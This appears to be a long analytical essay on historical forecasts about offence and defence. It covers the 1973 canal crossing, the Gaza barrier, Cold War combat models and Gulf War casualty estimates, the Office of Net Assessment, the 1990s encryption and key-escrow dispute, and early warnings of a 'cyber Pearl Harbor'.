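The estimate was reasonable for the methods that both armies knew. When Egyptian officers discussed a crossing in 1969, most of them proposed making a breach with bombs, artillery or explosives. Baki Zaki Youssef, an officer at the meeting, recalls in Watani's *44 years on Egypt’s great victory of modern times* that these plans needed 12 to 15 hours. He had worked on the Aswan High Dam, where crews used high-pressure water pumps to remove huge quantities of sand, and he suggested doing the same with water from the canal. In Egyptian trials, five British pumps washed away 1,500 cubic meters of sand in three hours, and stronger German pumps later cut this to two hours.

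Egypt attacked on the afternoon of October 6, 1973. The National says its engineers broke through in less than three hours, while Misbar (2024) reports 80 breaches in four and a half. The shorter time may refer to the earliest gaps. Israeli planners had expected the work to take at least 24 hours, so by either account the engineers were at least five times faster. Tanks also needed bridges, but the first opened that evening.

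Few Israeli troops were there to use what delay the wall did cause. According to Weapons and Warfare, about 450 men held sixteen forts along a hundred miles of canal, with 91 tanks in the forward brigade. The forts were about six miles apart and held an average of 28 men each, and most of the Egyptian boats crossed between them, out of view. Egypt's commanders had prepared for 10,000 deaths in the crossing, and by their own final count they lost 280 men.

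Israel's defense depended less on the wall than on reservists, who needed two or three days to reach the canal in strength. Planners expected about 48 hours' warning from intelligence and at least 24 more while the wall held up tanks, or about 72 hours in all. The firm warning came about ten hours before the attack, and the Egyptians took about six more to open gaps in the wall and build the first bridge, so Israel had about 16 hours.

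An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put most of the blame on military intelligence. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) explains that analysts believed Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai until it had a much stronger air force, and they fitted each new warning sign to that belief. Even a perfect estimate of the breaching time would have helped only if Israel had then moved troops closer. Ten days after the Egyptian crossing, Israeli forces crossed the canal in the other direction and went on to surround an Egyptian army, so the first crossing did not decide the campaign.

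### The Gaza barrier

Israel completed a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in December 2021. Its underground wall, fitted with sensors, was meant to stop Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, from tunneling into Israel (DW, *Israel completes 'iron wall' along Gaza border*, 2021). The fence above ground was about six meters high and had cameras, more sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Hanauer and Connell put the cost at $1.5 billion. Benny Gantz, the defense minister, said the project "deprives Hamas of one of the capabilities it tried to develop" (Ynet, *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*).

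Gantz was largely right about the tunnels. On October 7, 2023, Hamas instead led an attack above ground, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the Israeli military's inquiry found the barrier had pushed Hamas to develop ways of invading without tunnels. The attackers knew where the sensors were and immediately destroyed them or cut their power. JNS reports that the military counted about 5,500 attackers entering Israel, most of them through 114 breaches in the fence.

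The army relied on the fence for more than its designers intended. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* reports the inquiry's finding that they meant it to handle riots and delay small raids. Yet commanders trusted it so much that they reduced the number of troops along the border. The regional command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 people at two places, and the attack was more than seventy times as large. Eighteen soldiers died in the area around the Paga outpost, which fell in the attack. The inquiry into its fall found that troops had prepared mainly for disturbances at the fence and had not trained properly for a large raid, according to Ynet's *IDF probe*.

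The underground wall held, but attackers breached the fence above it, and there were too few soldiers behind them. This was partly because Israel's leaders had confidence in the barrier, but they also considered Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank more urgent and believed that Hamas didn't want a war. The military now says a fence is of little use without surveillance, firepower and enough soldiers. The Russian lines that stopped a Ukrainian offensive in 2023 had all of these.

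Israeli intelligence had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, which included using drones to knock out the cameras. Senior officers judged that Hamas couldn't carry it out. Hanauer and Connell also describe repeated warnings from border lookouts and from an intelligence sergeant known as "V", who wrote that Hamas units were already practicing the plan. One of the military's investigations concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), which reports that the army's chief of staff honored V at a ceremony in October 2026 for warning of a large surprise assault.

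A committee that reviewed 25 of the military's investigations found a few unsatisfactory, according to Israel National News. It did not examine how the army and the politicians had dealt with each other. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu long opposed an independent state commission like the one that followed the 1973 war. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that a newly elected parliament took a first step toward creating one in November 2026. For now, the main official account of why so few troops were behind the fence comes from the army, which had itself decided to station them elsewhere.

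## Net assessment and combat models, 1970s to 1991

During the Cold War, American analysts tried to judge attack and defense by explicit methods instead of officers' intuition. They worried most about central Europe, where NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across the German border. Nobody could test their forecasts without a war. Some analysts built mathematical models of combat, while a small Pentagon office under Andrew Marshall studied how the two sides were changing over decades.

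### Lanchester's square law

Many of the models descended from equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer and car maker, published in 1914. He imagined two forces in which every soldier can shoot at any soldier on the other side. Each force then loses men at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

Losses of A per minute = *b* × *B*

Losses of B per minute = *a* × *A*

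Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of soldiers still fighting, *a* is the number of enemies that each soldier in force A puts out of action per minute, and *b* is the same for force B. Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over the battle gives the square law, in which *A*₀ and *B*₀ are the starting numbers:

*a*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

A force's fighting strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a force with twice the men fires twice as many shots and loses half as large a share of its strength with each man lost.

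If Foch's 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders are all equally effective, *a* and *b* cancel out. When the last defender falls, the square of the number of attackers left is 4,000,000 minus 1,000,000, so about 1,732 remain. The attackers have lost about 268 men to the defenders' 1,000. If each defender is four times as effective as each attacker, the two sides are evenly matched. Bloch's estimate of the value of a trench implies that each defender is eight times as effective, in which case the defenders destroy the whole attacking force and have about 707 men left.

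The analyst has to include the effects of terrain and skill in *a* and *b*, usually by guessing. The law leaves out surprise, because it assumes both sides start firing at the same moment. It also assumes they fight until one side has nobody left, whereas real armies usually retreat or surrender long before that.

The best-known confirmation of the law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island where withdrawal was impossible and about 21,000 Japanese troops fought American marines almost to the last man in 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel applied the equations to the battle, and his curve closely matched the daily American troop numbers. But he had calculated *a* and *b* from the same battle. Their values implied that each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, a figure nobody could have known before the landing. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tried several versions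 of the equations on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, two large land battles of the Second World War, and found that none of the basic laws fitted well.

### The three-to-one rule

In 1982 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in central Europe. He relied partly on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. James Edmonds, the British official historian of the First World War, had traced this rule to the German army and said it applied to opponents equal in courage, training, morale and equipment.

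Mearsheimer measured each side in armored division equivalents, a score that compares a unit's weapons with those of an American armored division. He thought that if NATO mobilized promptly, it could keep the Warsaw Pact's overall advantage below two to one. An attacker with that advantage can still gather far more than three to one in one sector, so his argument also depended on the limited space for attacking forces. If nine divisions attack one, but the ground has room for only three of them at a time, the ratio at the front is three to one, and the defender can bring up reserves while the other six wait.

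Joshua Epstein, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, criticized the three-to-one rule in 1988. He pointed out that attackers had often won with a smaller advantage, and that analysts can't predict from a single ratio how long a battle will last or how much ground will change hands. If combat follows Lanchester's square law, an even fight at three to one also requires each defender to be nine times as effective as each attacker, which is an implausibly large benefit to get from a defensive position.

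Epstein rejected Lanchester's equations too, and proposed the Adaptive Dynamic Model, in which each side has a rate of loss it is willing to accept. When the defender's losses exceed that rate, he gives up ground to save men. The attacker presses harder or slows down depending on his own losses. The model accounted for withdrawal, but the analyst had to guess how much loss each army would tolerate.

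Mearsheimer replied in 1989 that the rule described an average and that some attackers would win with less, which makes the rule hard to refute. Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who compiled data on historical battles, argued the same year that raw numbers meant little without adjustments for terrain, posture and troop quality. But commanders without a large numerical advantage tend to attack only when they have some other advantage, such as surprise, so data like Dupuy's make attacks at low force ratios look safer than they are.

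Mearsheimer and Epstein both thought NATO had a good chance of holding, so they disagreed more about method than about the outcome. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 without a war, so nobody found out whether they were right. But both men also made forecasts about the Gulf War, which was fought that year.

### Forecasts of American deaths in the Gulf War

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and fortified the border with Saudi Arabia, where an American-led coalition assembled more than half a million troops. Epstein used his model to estimate how many casualties the United States would suffer in driving the Iraqis out. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group led by retired officers, made its own estimate. Senator Edward Kennedy, who opposed going to war, gave the Senate a weekly casualty figure that he attributed to military experts. Mearsheimer argued without a model,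 in newspaper articles of January and February 1991, that the Iraqi army couldn't fight a mobile armored battle, had worse tanks and artillery and no effective air cover, and had placed its reserves too far forward.

The coalition began bombing Iraq and its army on January 17, 1991, and on February 24 it began a ground war that lasted 100 hours. Combat killed 148 Americans over the whole war. The table compares the forecasts with that number.

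| Forecaster | Method | Forecast for the United States | Compared with 148 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Defense Information | Estimate by a group led by retired officers | 10,000 deaths | 68 times too high |
| Kennedy | Figures attributed to military experts | 700 deaths a week, or 4,200 in six weeks | 28 times too high |
| Epstein | Adaptive Dynamic Model | About 1,000 to 4,000 deaths | 7 to 27 times too high |
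| Mearsheimer | Comparison of the two armies' skill, weapons and positions | Losses below 1,000 | Correct |

Mearsheimer was right even if his "losses" include the 467 Americans wounded in action. Another 145 or so died in accidents or from illness during the war, but the higher forecasts were still too high even with those deaths included. The Iraqi army caused only some of the 148 combat deaths. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia killed 28, which leaves 85 deaths from all the other fighting on land, at sea and in the air.

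Epstein's method was more explicit than Mearsheimer's, but any attrition model has to assume how many of the attacker's weapons the defender will destroy for each one it loses. That ratio depends on how well the defender fights, and Mearsheimer had concentrated on judging how well the Iraqis would fight. One war can't show that informed judgment generally beats a model, and his forecast was loose enough that any number below 1,000 would have fit it.

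Dupuy published separate estimates for several campaign plans and predicted the highest losses for a frontal attack. In October 1990 American commanders had only enough troops to attack straight into Kuwait, and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, feared heavy casualties. President George H. W. Bush then sent a second army corps, which allowed the coalition to go around the Iraqi fortifications through the desert to the west. Fear of casualties therefore helped to prevent them, but the change of plan is a poor excuse for the forecasts made in January 1991, because Bush had announced the larger force two months earlier.

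### Technology, skill and Iraqi errors

Many people attributed the low losses to American technology. Precision bombs destroyed Iraqi headquarters and bridges, and thermal sights let M1A1 tank crews see and hit Iraqi tanks through darkness, smoke and blowing sand. At the battle of 73 Easting, on February 26, one American cavalry troop came out of a sandstorm and destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing a vehicle.

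Biddle, whose book *Military Power* stresses how armies use their weapons, disputed this explanation in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. He noted that American marines with much older tanks had also suffered very few losses. Bombing had not removed all resistance either. Some Republican Guard units, the best in the Iraqi army, still had many of their tanks and fought back. But those units had made serious mistakes. They had surrounded their tanks with piles of loose sand, which American shells could pass through, instead of digging the tanks into the ground. They also had not posted lookouts far enough forward, so the Americans surprised them.

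Biddle concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi mistakes gave the Americans easy targets, and thermal sights let the Americans exploit mistakes that a less well-equipped attacker might have missed. He tested this by changing the conditions in computer simulations based on a detailed reconstruction of 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis prepared their positions properly or the Americans had no thermal sights. If he is right, a forecaster who assumed a competent Iraqi army wasn't foolish to expect thousands of casualties, and the result in 1991 is a bad guide to a war against a skilled opponent.

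Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected in 1997 that Biddle had drawn too much from one small battle and had given air power too little credit. Daryl Press, another political scientist, questioned whether the Americans had needed both advantages. The marines' experience can support Press as well as Biddle, because if troops with old tanks did almost as well, superior skill may have been enough. But the marines mostly faced weaker Iraqi divisions, many of whose soldiers wanted to surrender. The simulations are themselves a kind of combat model, though with much better data than anyone had before the war.

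Besides digging its positions badly, Iraq let the coalition build up its forces for five months without attacking them, and Saddam Hussein left his western flank almost open. American intelligence estimated that Iraq had more than 540,000 troops in the area, far more than it actually had. A later study for the US Air Force estimated about 336,000 in mid-January and 200,000 to 222,000 when the ground attack began, after weeks of bombing and desertion.

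Under the square law, an army with 39 percent of the expected soldiers has only about 15 percent of the expected fighting strength, and a much stronger attacker's losses fall in roughly the same proportion. A wrong headcount could therefore have made a casualty forecast several times too high, even if the forecaster had understood the weapons perfectly.

### How Marshall's office worked

Marshall didn't expect a model to predict the outcome of a war. He had studied economics and worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, before he set up the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973. He ran the office until January 2015. Net assessment compares rivals' long-term strengths, weaknesses and habits, including how each side sees the contest. Marshall's studies often looked back decades and ahead twenty or thirty years, because a trend that doesn't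 show up in one year's budget can decide a long rivalry.

He looked especially for asymmetries, differences between the rivals that one of them could exploit. Soviet leaders had an enormous border to guard and remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, so they spent heavily on air defense. As long as the United States kept bombers that could fly in low, they had a reason to keep buying radars, fighters and missiles, which left less money for an attack on NATO. This approach turned Jervis's question about the cost of offsetting each dollar a rival spends into a strategy.

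Marshall also wanted analysts to reconstruct the Soviet Union's own assessment of the balance. He warned that they could not do this by changing a few numbers in an American calculation, because Soviet officers might worry about different scenarios and measure success differently. A force deters an opponent only if the opponent himself calculates that he would lose. In 1988 the political scientist Eliot Cohen made a related complaint, that scholars who were optimistic about NATO had counted divisions without paying enough attention to how Soviet commanders planned to fight.

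The office was supposed to diagnose a problem and leave the remedy to others. This was useful because people who have recommended a weapon have a reason to be optimistic about it. But Marshall pressed other agencies when he thought their figures were wrong. He argued that the Central Intelligence Agency was underestimating the burden of Soviet military spending, and in 1976 the agency raised its estimate from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent.

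### The 1992 study of a military-technical revolution

In the early 1980s Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that accurate long-range conventional weapons linked to good sensors could become almost as destructive to an army as nuclear weapons. Soviet writers called this a military-technical revolution. Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, whether they were right. Krepinevich completed *The Military-Technical Revolution*, the office's most influential public assessment, in July 1992.

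Krepinevich agreed with the Soviet writers that a revolution had begun. He thought the new technology needed the right tactics and organizations, and that whoever developed them would gain the most. He compared the Gulf War with the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British first used tanks in large numbers but nobody yet knew how best to use them. He also expected the American lead to shrink. Once other countries had precision weapons, they could threaten the ports, airfields and bases through which the United States had moved its army to Saudi Arabia.

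The study was right about the direction of change. About 8 percent of the bombs and missiles American aircraft used in 1991 were guided, compared with about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. China later built many accurate missiles that could reach American bases in the western Pacific, including some designed to hit aircraft carriers.

The timing of the study's predictions is almost impossible to score because Krepinevich attached no dates or probabilities to most of his claims. The Chinese missile threat took roughly two decades to mature, and he could have claimed success if it had taken one decade or three. The study also contained little about the political results of military success. In 2003 American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks with the kind of weapons Krepinevich had described, then spent years fighting insurgents against whom those weapons were much less useful.

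The forecast may also have helped bring about what it predicted. In 2012 Chen Zhou, a Chinese general who had helped write his country's defense policy papers, told *The Economist* that Chinese officers had closely studied the American work on this revolution and translated everything Marshall wrote. China had other reasons to want long-range missiles, above all the Gulf War and its own dispute over Taiwan, so Marshall's influence is hard to measure.

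### The order to close the office

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned its civilian employees within the department and returned its military staff to their services, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025).

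RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, considered the closure at least partly political. The day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". The office had paid for research by Stefan Halper, an academic who was also an FBI informant during the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Saving money can't have been much of a motive, since CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, put the office's staff at only about a dozen and its research budget at about $20 million.

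The office took China seriously early, and CNAS defended the office's record by crediting it with foreseeing China's military challenge to the United States several decades ahead. But *Asia 2025*, a study the office sponsored in 1999, argued that a strong China would challenge the existing order and that a weak one might turn to military adventures, so almost anything China did would have fitted one of the two predictions.

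Outsiders can't check most of the office's other work. Cohen wrote in 2019 that many of its products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). The assessments that became public are probably better than average, because former staff and admirers had more reason to talk about the successes. The Times also noted that the office took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon avoided, so some of its work had no immediate use. Such research should produce many failures, but almost none of them are public.

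In October 2025, about seven months after ordering the closure, Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget and a lower rank.

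## Predictions on both sides of the 1990s encryption dispute

Americans' 1990s predictions about encryption are easier to check than Krepinevich's undated forecast, because the courts have counted since 2000 how often encryption defeats a police wiretap. In this dispute, the attacker is anyone who eavesdrops, including a police officer with a warrant, and the defenders are the people trying to keep their conversation private.

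Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In older systems both people needed the same secret key, so they had to share it safely first. Public-key encryption, which academic researchers published in the 1970s, gives each person a pair of linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key can decrypt it, so strangers can exchange secrets without meeting. By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could do this. The government responded with key escrow, a system in which someone stores a copy of the key that officials can obtain, normally with a court order.

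### What each side predicted

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a House committee in March 1995 that unless Washington settled the encryption issue soon, criminals' telephone conversations would become indecipherable to the police. In *Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1997), he told senators that widespread encryption without key recovery, a form of escrow, "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He reported that encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1996, up from 5 the year before. Freeh was predicting both that police would be unable to read a large share of their wiretaps and that they would therefore fail to solve or prevent many serious crimes.

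Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, belonged to the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who wanted to use cryptography to limit the power of governments. In November 1992 he sent the group's mailing list *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), which he had written in 1988. He predicted that encryption would completely change governments' ability to regulate, to tax and to keep secrets, and that within ten years the technology would be affordable and "essentially unstoppable". He also expected anonymous markets in stolen material, state secrets and assassinations.

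American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms license to sell it abroad. Computer industry witnesses told Congress that these export controls would simply send customers to foreign firms. In 1996 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group for large computer makers, warned that American companies could lose up to $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the controls.

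### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), officials worried that criminals would use it and persuaded AT&T to switch to a new system from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic eavesdropping service. The government announced this system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

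1. The two telephones agree on a secret key for the call.
2. Each chip sends a block of data that contains its serial number and a copy of the call's key, encrypted with another key unique to that chip.
3. Officials with a court order record the call and read the serial number.
4. Two government agencies each hold a share of the chip's unique key. Officials combine the shares, recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation.

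In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a card from the same family of devices and found that the receiving chip checked the block of data with a checksum of only 16 bits. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass. A user could try random blocks until his own chip accepted one. The other chip would accept it too, but officials who opened it would find no usable key. On Blaze's card the search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for most telephone calls but fast enough for files and email.

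The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had adopted Clipper as a federal standard, replied in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) that the system still met its basic goal of protecting users while allowing lawful wiretaps. The reply was partly right, because few criminals would have bothered with Blaze's trick. But the agency also described Clipper as voluntary, and a criminal who knew that the government could read one product would buy another. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip. Its telephone devices cost more than $1,000 each, and the government had to promise to buy a large number of them.

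The FBI then tried to make key escrow mandatory. In September 1997, law enforcement officials asked a Senate panel to require escrow in all encryption products sold or distributed in the United States (McCullagh, 1997, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*). Congress never passed such a law.

### The end of most export controls

By then a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had disagreed with the FBI's position. In its May 1996 report, the committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even allowing for the difficulties it would cause the police. Most members were cleared to see secret evidence, and the committee reported that people could debate the policy sensibly without it. It recommended easing export controls in stages and trying escrow inside the government before pressing it on anyone else. It also advised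 the government, rightly as it turned out, to help the police develop new ways of gathering evidence.

For most of the decade, exporters could easily get permission to sell only encryption with keys of about 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in less than 13 days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to private customers in almost every country after a single government review.

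The industry's forecast can't be scored properly, because the relaxation came in the forecast's target year. American companies still dominated the world market for operating systems and web browsers, so the controls had not ruined them. The National Research Council had estimated the lost sales at a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which is consistent with a much larger loss.

The controls probably hurt security more than sales. Many products still supported the weak keys long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them. Blaze (2011), in *Wiretapping and Cryptography Today*, argues that a decade of official discouragement of encryption gave criminals a long head start on the internet, in the same years that officials began to warn of destructive cyberattacks.

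### What the wiretap reports show

The U.S. Congress ordered a count, in *Public Law 106-197*, of the wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption and of those they could not read because of it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the count, and the table gives its figures for selected years. The figures cover federal and state criminal cases but not foreign intelligence.

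| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Encryption encountered | Not readable | Share not readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 478 | 441 | 18% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

Judging by wiretap statistics, Freeh's prediction looked wrong for about fifteen years. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in *wiretaps and encryption* (2007) that investigators had reported no encrypted wiretaps in 2006. *Wiretap Report 2012* (2013) was the first to include cases in which investigators couldn't read encrypted messages, and it listed only four. The Mercatus Center (2016) counted 15 wiretaps defeated by encryption out of 32,539 from 2001 to 2014.

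The rise began soon afterward. Encrypted state wiretaps more than doubled, from 146 in 2018 to 343 in 2019, according to the *2019 Wiretap Report* (2020). The 28 percent for 2025 is probably too low, because prosecutors sent in no data on 329 of that year's wiretaps, according to the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2025*. Of the remaining 1,406, investigators could not read 486, or about 35 percent.

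Freeh's first prediction was much too early, but it looks far better in 2026 than it did in 2011. Blaze wrote in 2011 that the right response to warnings of this kind was "healthy skepticism", and that technology would increasingly favor the eavesdropper unless computer security made some unforeseen breakthrough. For police wiretaps, the trend has since gone the other way without such a breakthrough, probably mainly because products changed. In April 2016 WhatsApp, which had about a billion users, finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all of them. With this encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company can't give them to the police. Freeh had worried about criminals who would seek out encryption, but most of them seem to have received it by default about twenty years later, in an app they already used.

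Freeh's second prediction, that encryption would devastate the fight against crime, has much less support. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, compared with 4,448 in 2015, even though judges authorized fewer than half as many wiretaps in 2025. A wiretap that encounters encryption can still be useful, since the suspect may also make unencrypted calls. The number of arrests varies a lot from year to year, though, and was above 10,000 in 2019. The rate of violent crime in the United States was about 40 percent lower in 2024 than in 1997, but it might have fallen further without encryption.

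### Losses that are hard to count

The FBI has long argued that the wiretap count misses most of the problem. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said in 2015 that agents don't pursue a wiretap when they expect the suspect to use an encrypted device, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). If she is right, the count omits cases in which encryption kept agents from seeking a wiretap. Authorized wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, as her argument would predict, but part of the drop has other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024, and federal investigators lost time to government shutdowns in 2025.

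Hess's argument is reasonable, but the FBI overcounted badly when it tried to supply better numbers. It told Congress that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in the 2017 fiscal year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many phones more than once, and press reports put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000.

An earlier attempt to count the losses came from Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had defended Clipper and warned of the lawlessness that May welcomed. Denning and Baugh (1997) surveyed investigators and computer forensics specialists who might have encountered encryption. Encryption had not stopped most of the cases they heard about. Suspects gave up their passwords, or investigators guessed them, found the key on a disk or used other evidence. Denning came to think that her earlier warnings had been too strong, and she deserves credit for checking them. The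 survey dealt mainly with seized computers, and Denning and Baugh did not claim to have covered every agency.

### Ways around the cipher

Freeh and May both knew that nobody could break a good cipher, and wrongly concluded that nobody could get the message. An encrypted message also exists in readable form on the devices at each end, and often on a company's computers in between. In the early 1990s police could pick up many mobile calls with a radio receiver. By 2010 the phone networks encrypted those calls over the air, so, as Blaze explains, investigators tapped them at the phone company, where they were still unencrypted. When the FBI couldn't read the encrypted files of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected mobster, agents secretly installed a device on his computer that recorded his password as he typed it.

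Phones also produce evidence that encryption doesn't hide. A network has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call. In one robbery investigation, the FBI obtained 12,898 location records covering 127 days for a suspect named Timothy Carpenter. A 1990s wiretap couldn't have supplied those records. In 2011 the legal scholars Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad answered the FBI's complaint that it was "going dark" by arguing that such records had created a golden age for surveillance. Cloud storage helped investigators too, because Apple could usually decrypt the backups of phones that the police couldn't open.

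Location records and contact lists show who met whom, but a prosecutor may still need evidence of what people said to prove a conspiracy. The FBI may therefore have lost important evidence even if the total amount has grown.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, supplied the best evidence about intelligence agencies in 2013, when he gave journalists thousands of secret documents. They showed that the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk and tapped the links between Google's data centers, where messages traveled unencrypted. It also spent about $250 million a year on programs that included persuading companies to make their products easier to exploit. Snowden said that properly implemented encryption worked, but that the devices at each end were so insecure that the NSA could often get around it. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) complained that most of his colleagues thought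 the disclosures had nothing to do with them.

The NSA's success also led its targets to adapt. Google encrypted the links between its data centers, and Apple encrypted the contents of new iPhones by default in 2014. Although the NSA doesn't do ordinary police work, part of the later rise in unreadable wiretaps may therefore be a response to its surveillance.

### What happened to the cypherpunks' hopes

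May's main forecast failed. US federal taxes were about 17 percent of national output in both 1992 and 2024. Employers report most wages directly to the government, whether or not workers encrypt their email. Censorship also survived, and China blocked WhatsApp in 2017 without breaking its encryption.

May was right that anonymous markets would appear. Silk Road, which opened in 2011, sold drugs for the digital currency bitcoin to customers whose locations were hidden from the site. But in 2013 FBI agents arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, in a San Francisco library and seized his laptop while he was still logged in, so they didn't need to break his encryption.

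Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, concluded that the campaigners had beaten the government but that their victory had done "miserably little to save privacy". In *What happened to the crypto dream?, Part 2* (2013), he blamed this on the complexity of the subject, developers' lack of expertise, cost, problems of trust and the public's lack of awareness that encryption tools existed. The difficulty was evident in a 1999 experiment, in which Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, a free email encryption program from 1991. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted.

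Most companies also had little reason to help. A firm that earns money from advertising or lets customers search their old mail usually wants to be able to read its customers' data. A keynote talk published by Signal, the maker of an encrypted messaging app, argues that the campaigners of the 1990s saw the government as the only threat and wrongly trusted the market to protect privacy.

Narayanan wrote three years before WhatsApp finished its switch to end-to-end encryption, so his account is now too gloomy about private messaging. *Cypherpunk ideology*, a study of the movement, also credits the cypherpunks with helping to weaken export controls, defeat escrow and lay the foundations of cryptocurrencies. These achievements are considerable but much smaller than what May had predicted.

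### The dispute in 2026

Officials and companies still disagree about whether a company must be able to decrypt what its customers send. A 1994 law requires American telephone carriers to make their networks easy to tap. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* describes two kinds of proposals to extend that law. Some would apply it to more kinds of companies, and others would add duties for carriers, such as keeping the ability to decrypt messages.

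Critics of escrow had warned that people other than the police might get into a system built for the police. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. That December an official from the government's cybersecurity agency urged Americans to use encrypted messaging. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can still undo for a court.

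Britain has gone further than the United States. In early 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest protection from British customers. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order covering only British users.

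## Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor, 1991 to 2025

In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a computer security analyst, told a House subcommittee that the United States risked an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The phrase later became "cyber Pearl Harbor", meaning a sudden computer attack that causes physical damage, deaths or paralysis on a national scale. The 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans in a morning. By the end of 2025, no known computer attack anywhere had killed close to that many people.

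### Eligible Receiver and two teenagers

In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, repeated Schwartau's phrase and recommended spending $3 billion over five years on the military's networks, as Government Executive (1997) reported. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Coming Cyberwar*, the board expected the ability of terrorists, organized criminals and foreign spy agencies to attack American information systems to be "widespread" by 2005. The forecast was about right for criminals and spies, who were routinely breaking into American computers by then, but wrong for terrorists.

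The Pentagon tested its defenses that June in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A National Security Agency red team, a group that attacks a system as an opponent would, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the team broke into many defense computers with common hacking tools, changed and removed data, and interrupted email. It only simulated its attacks on power and telephone systems, but based them on weaknesses it thought were real.

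The red team's chief targeting officer later said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 percent of its capabilities. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) also presents evidence that the exercise had a physical component, including the staged hijacking of a ship.

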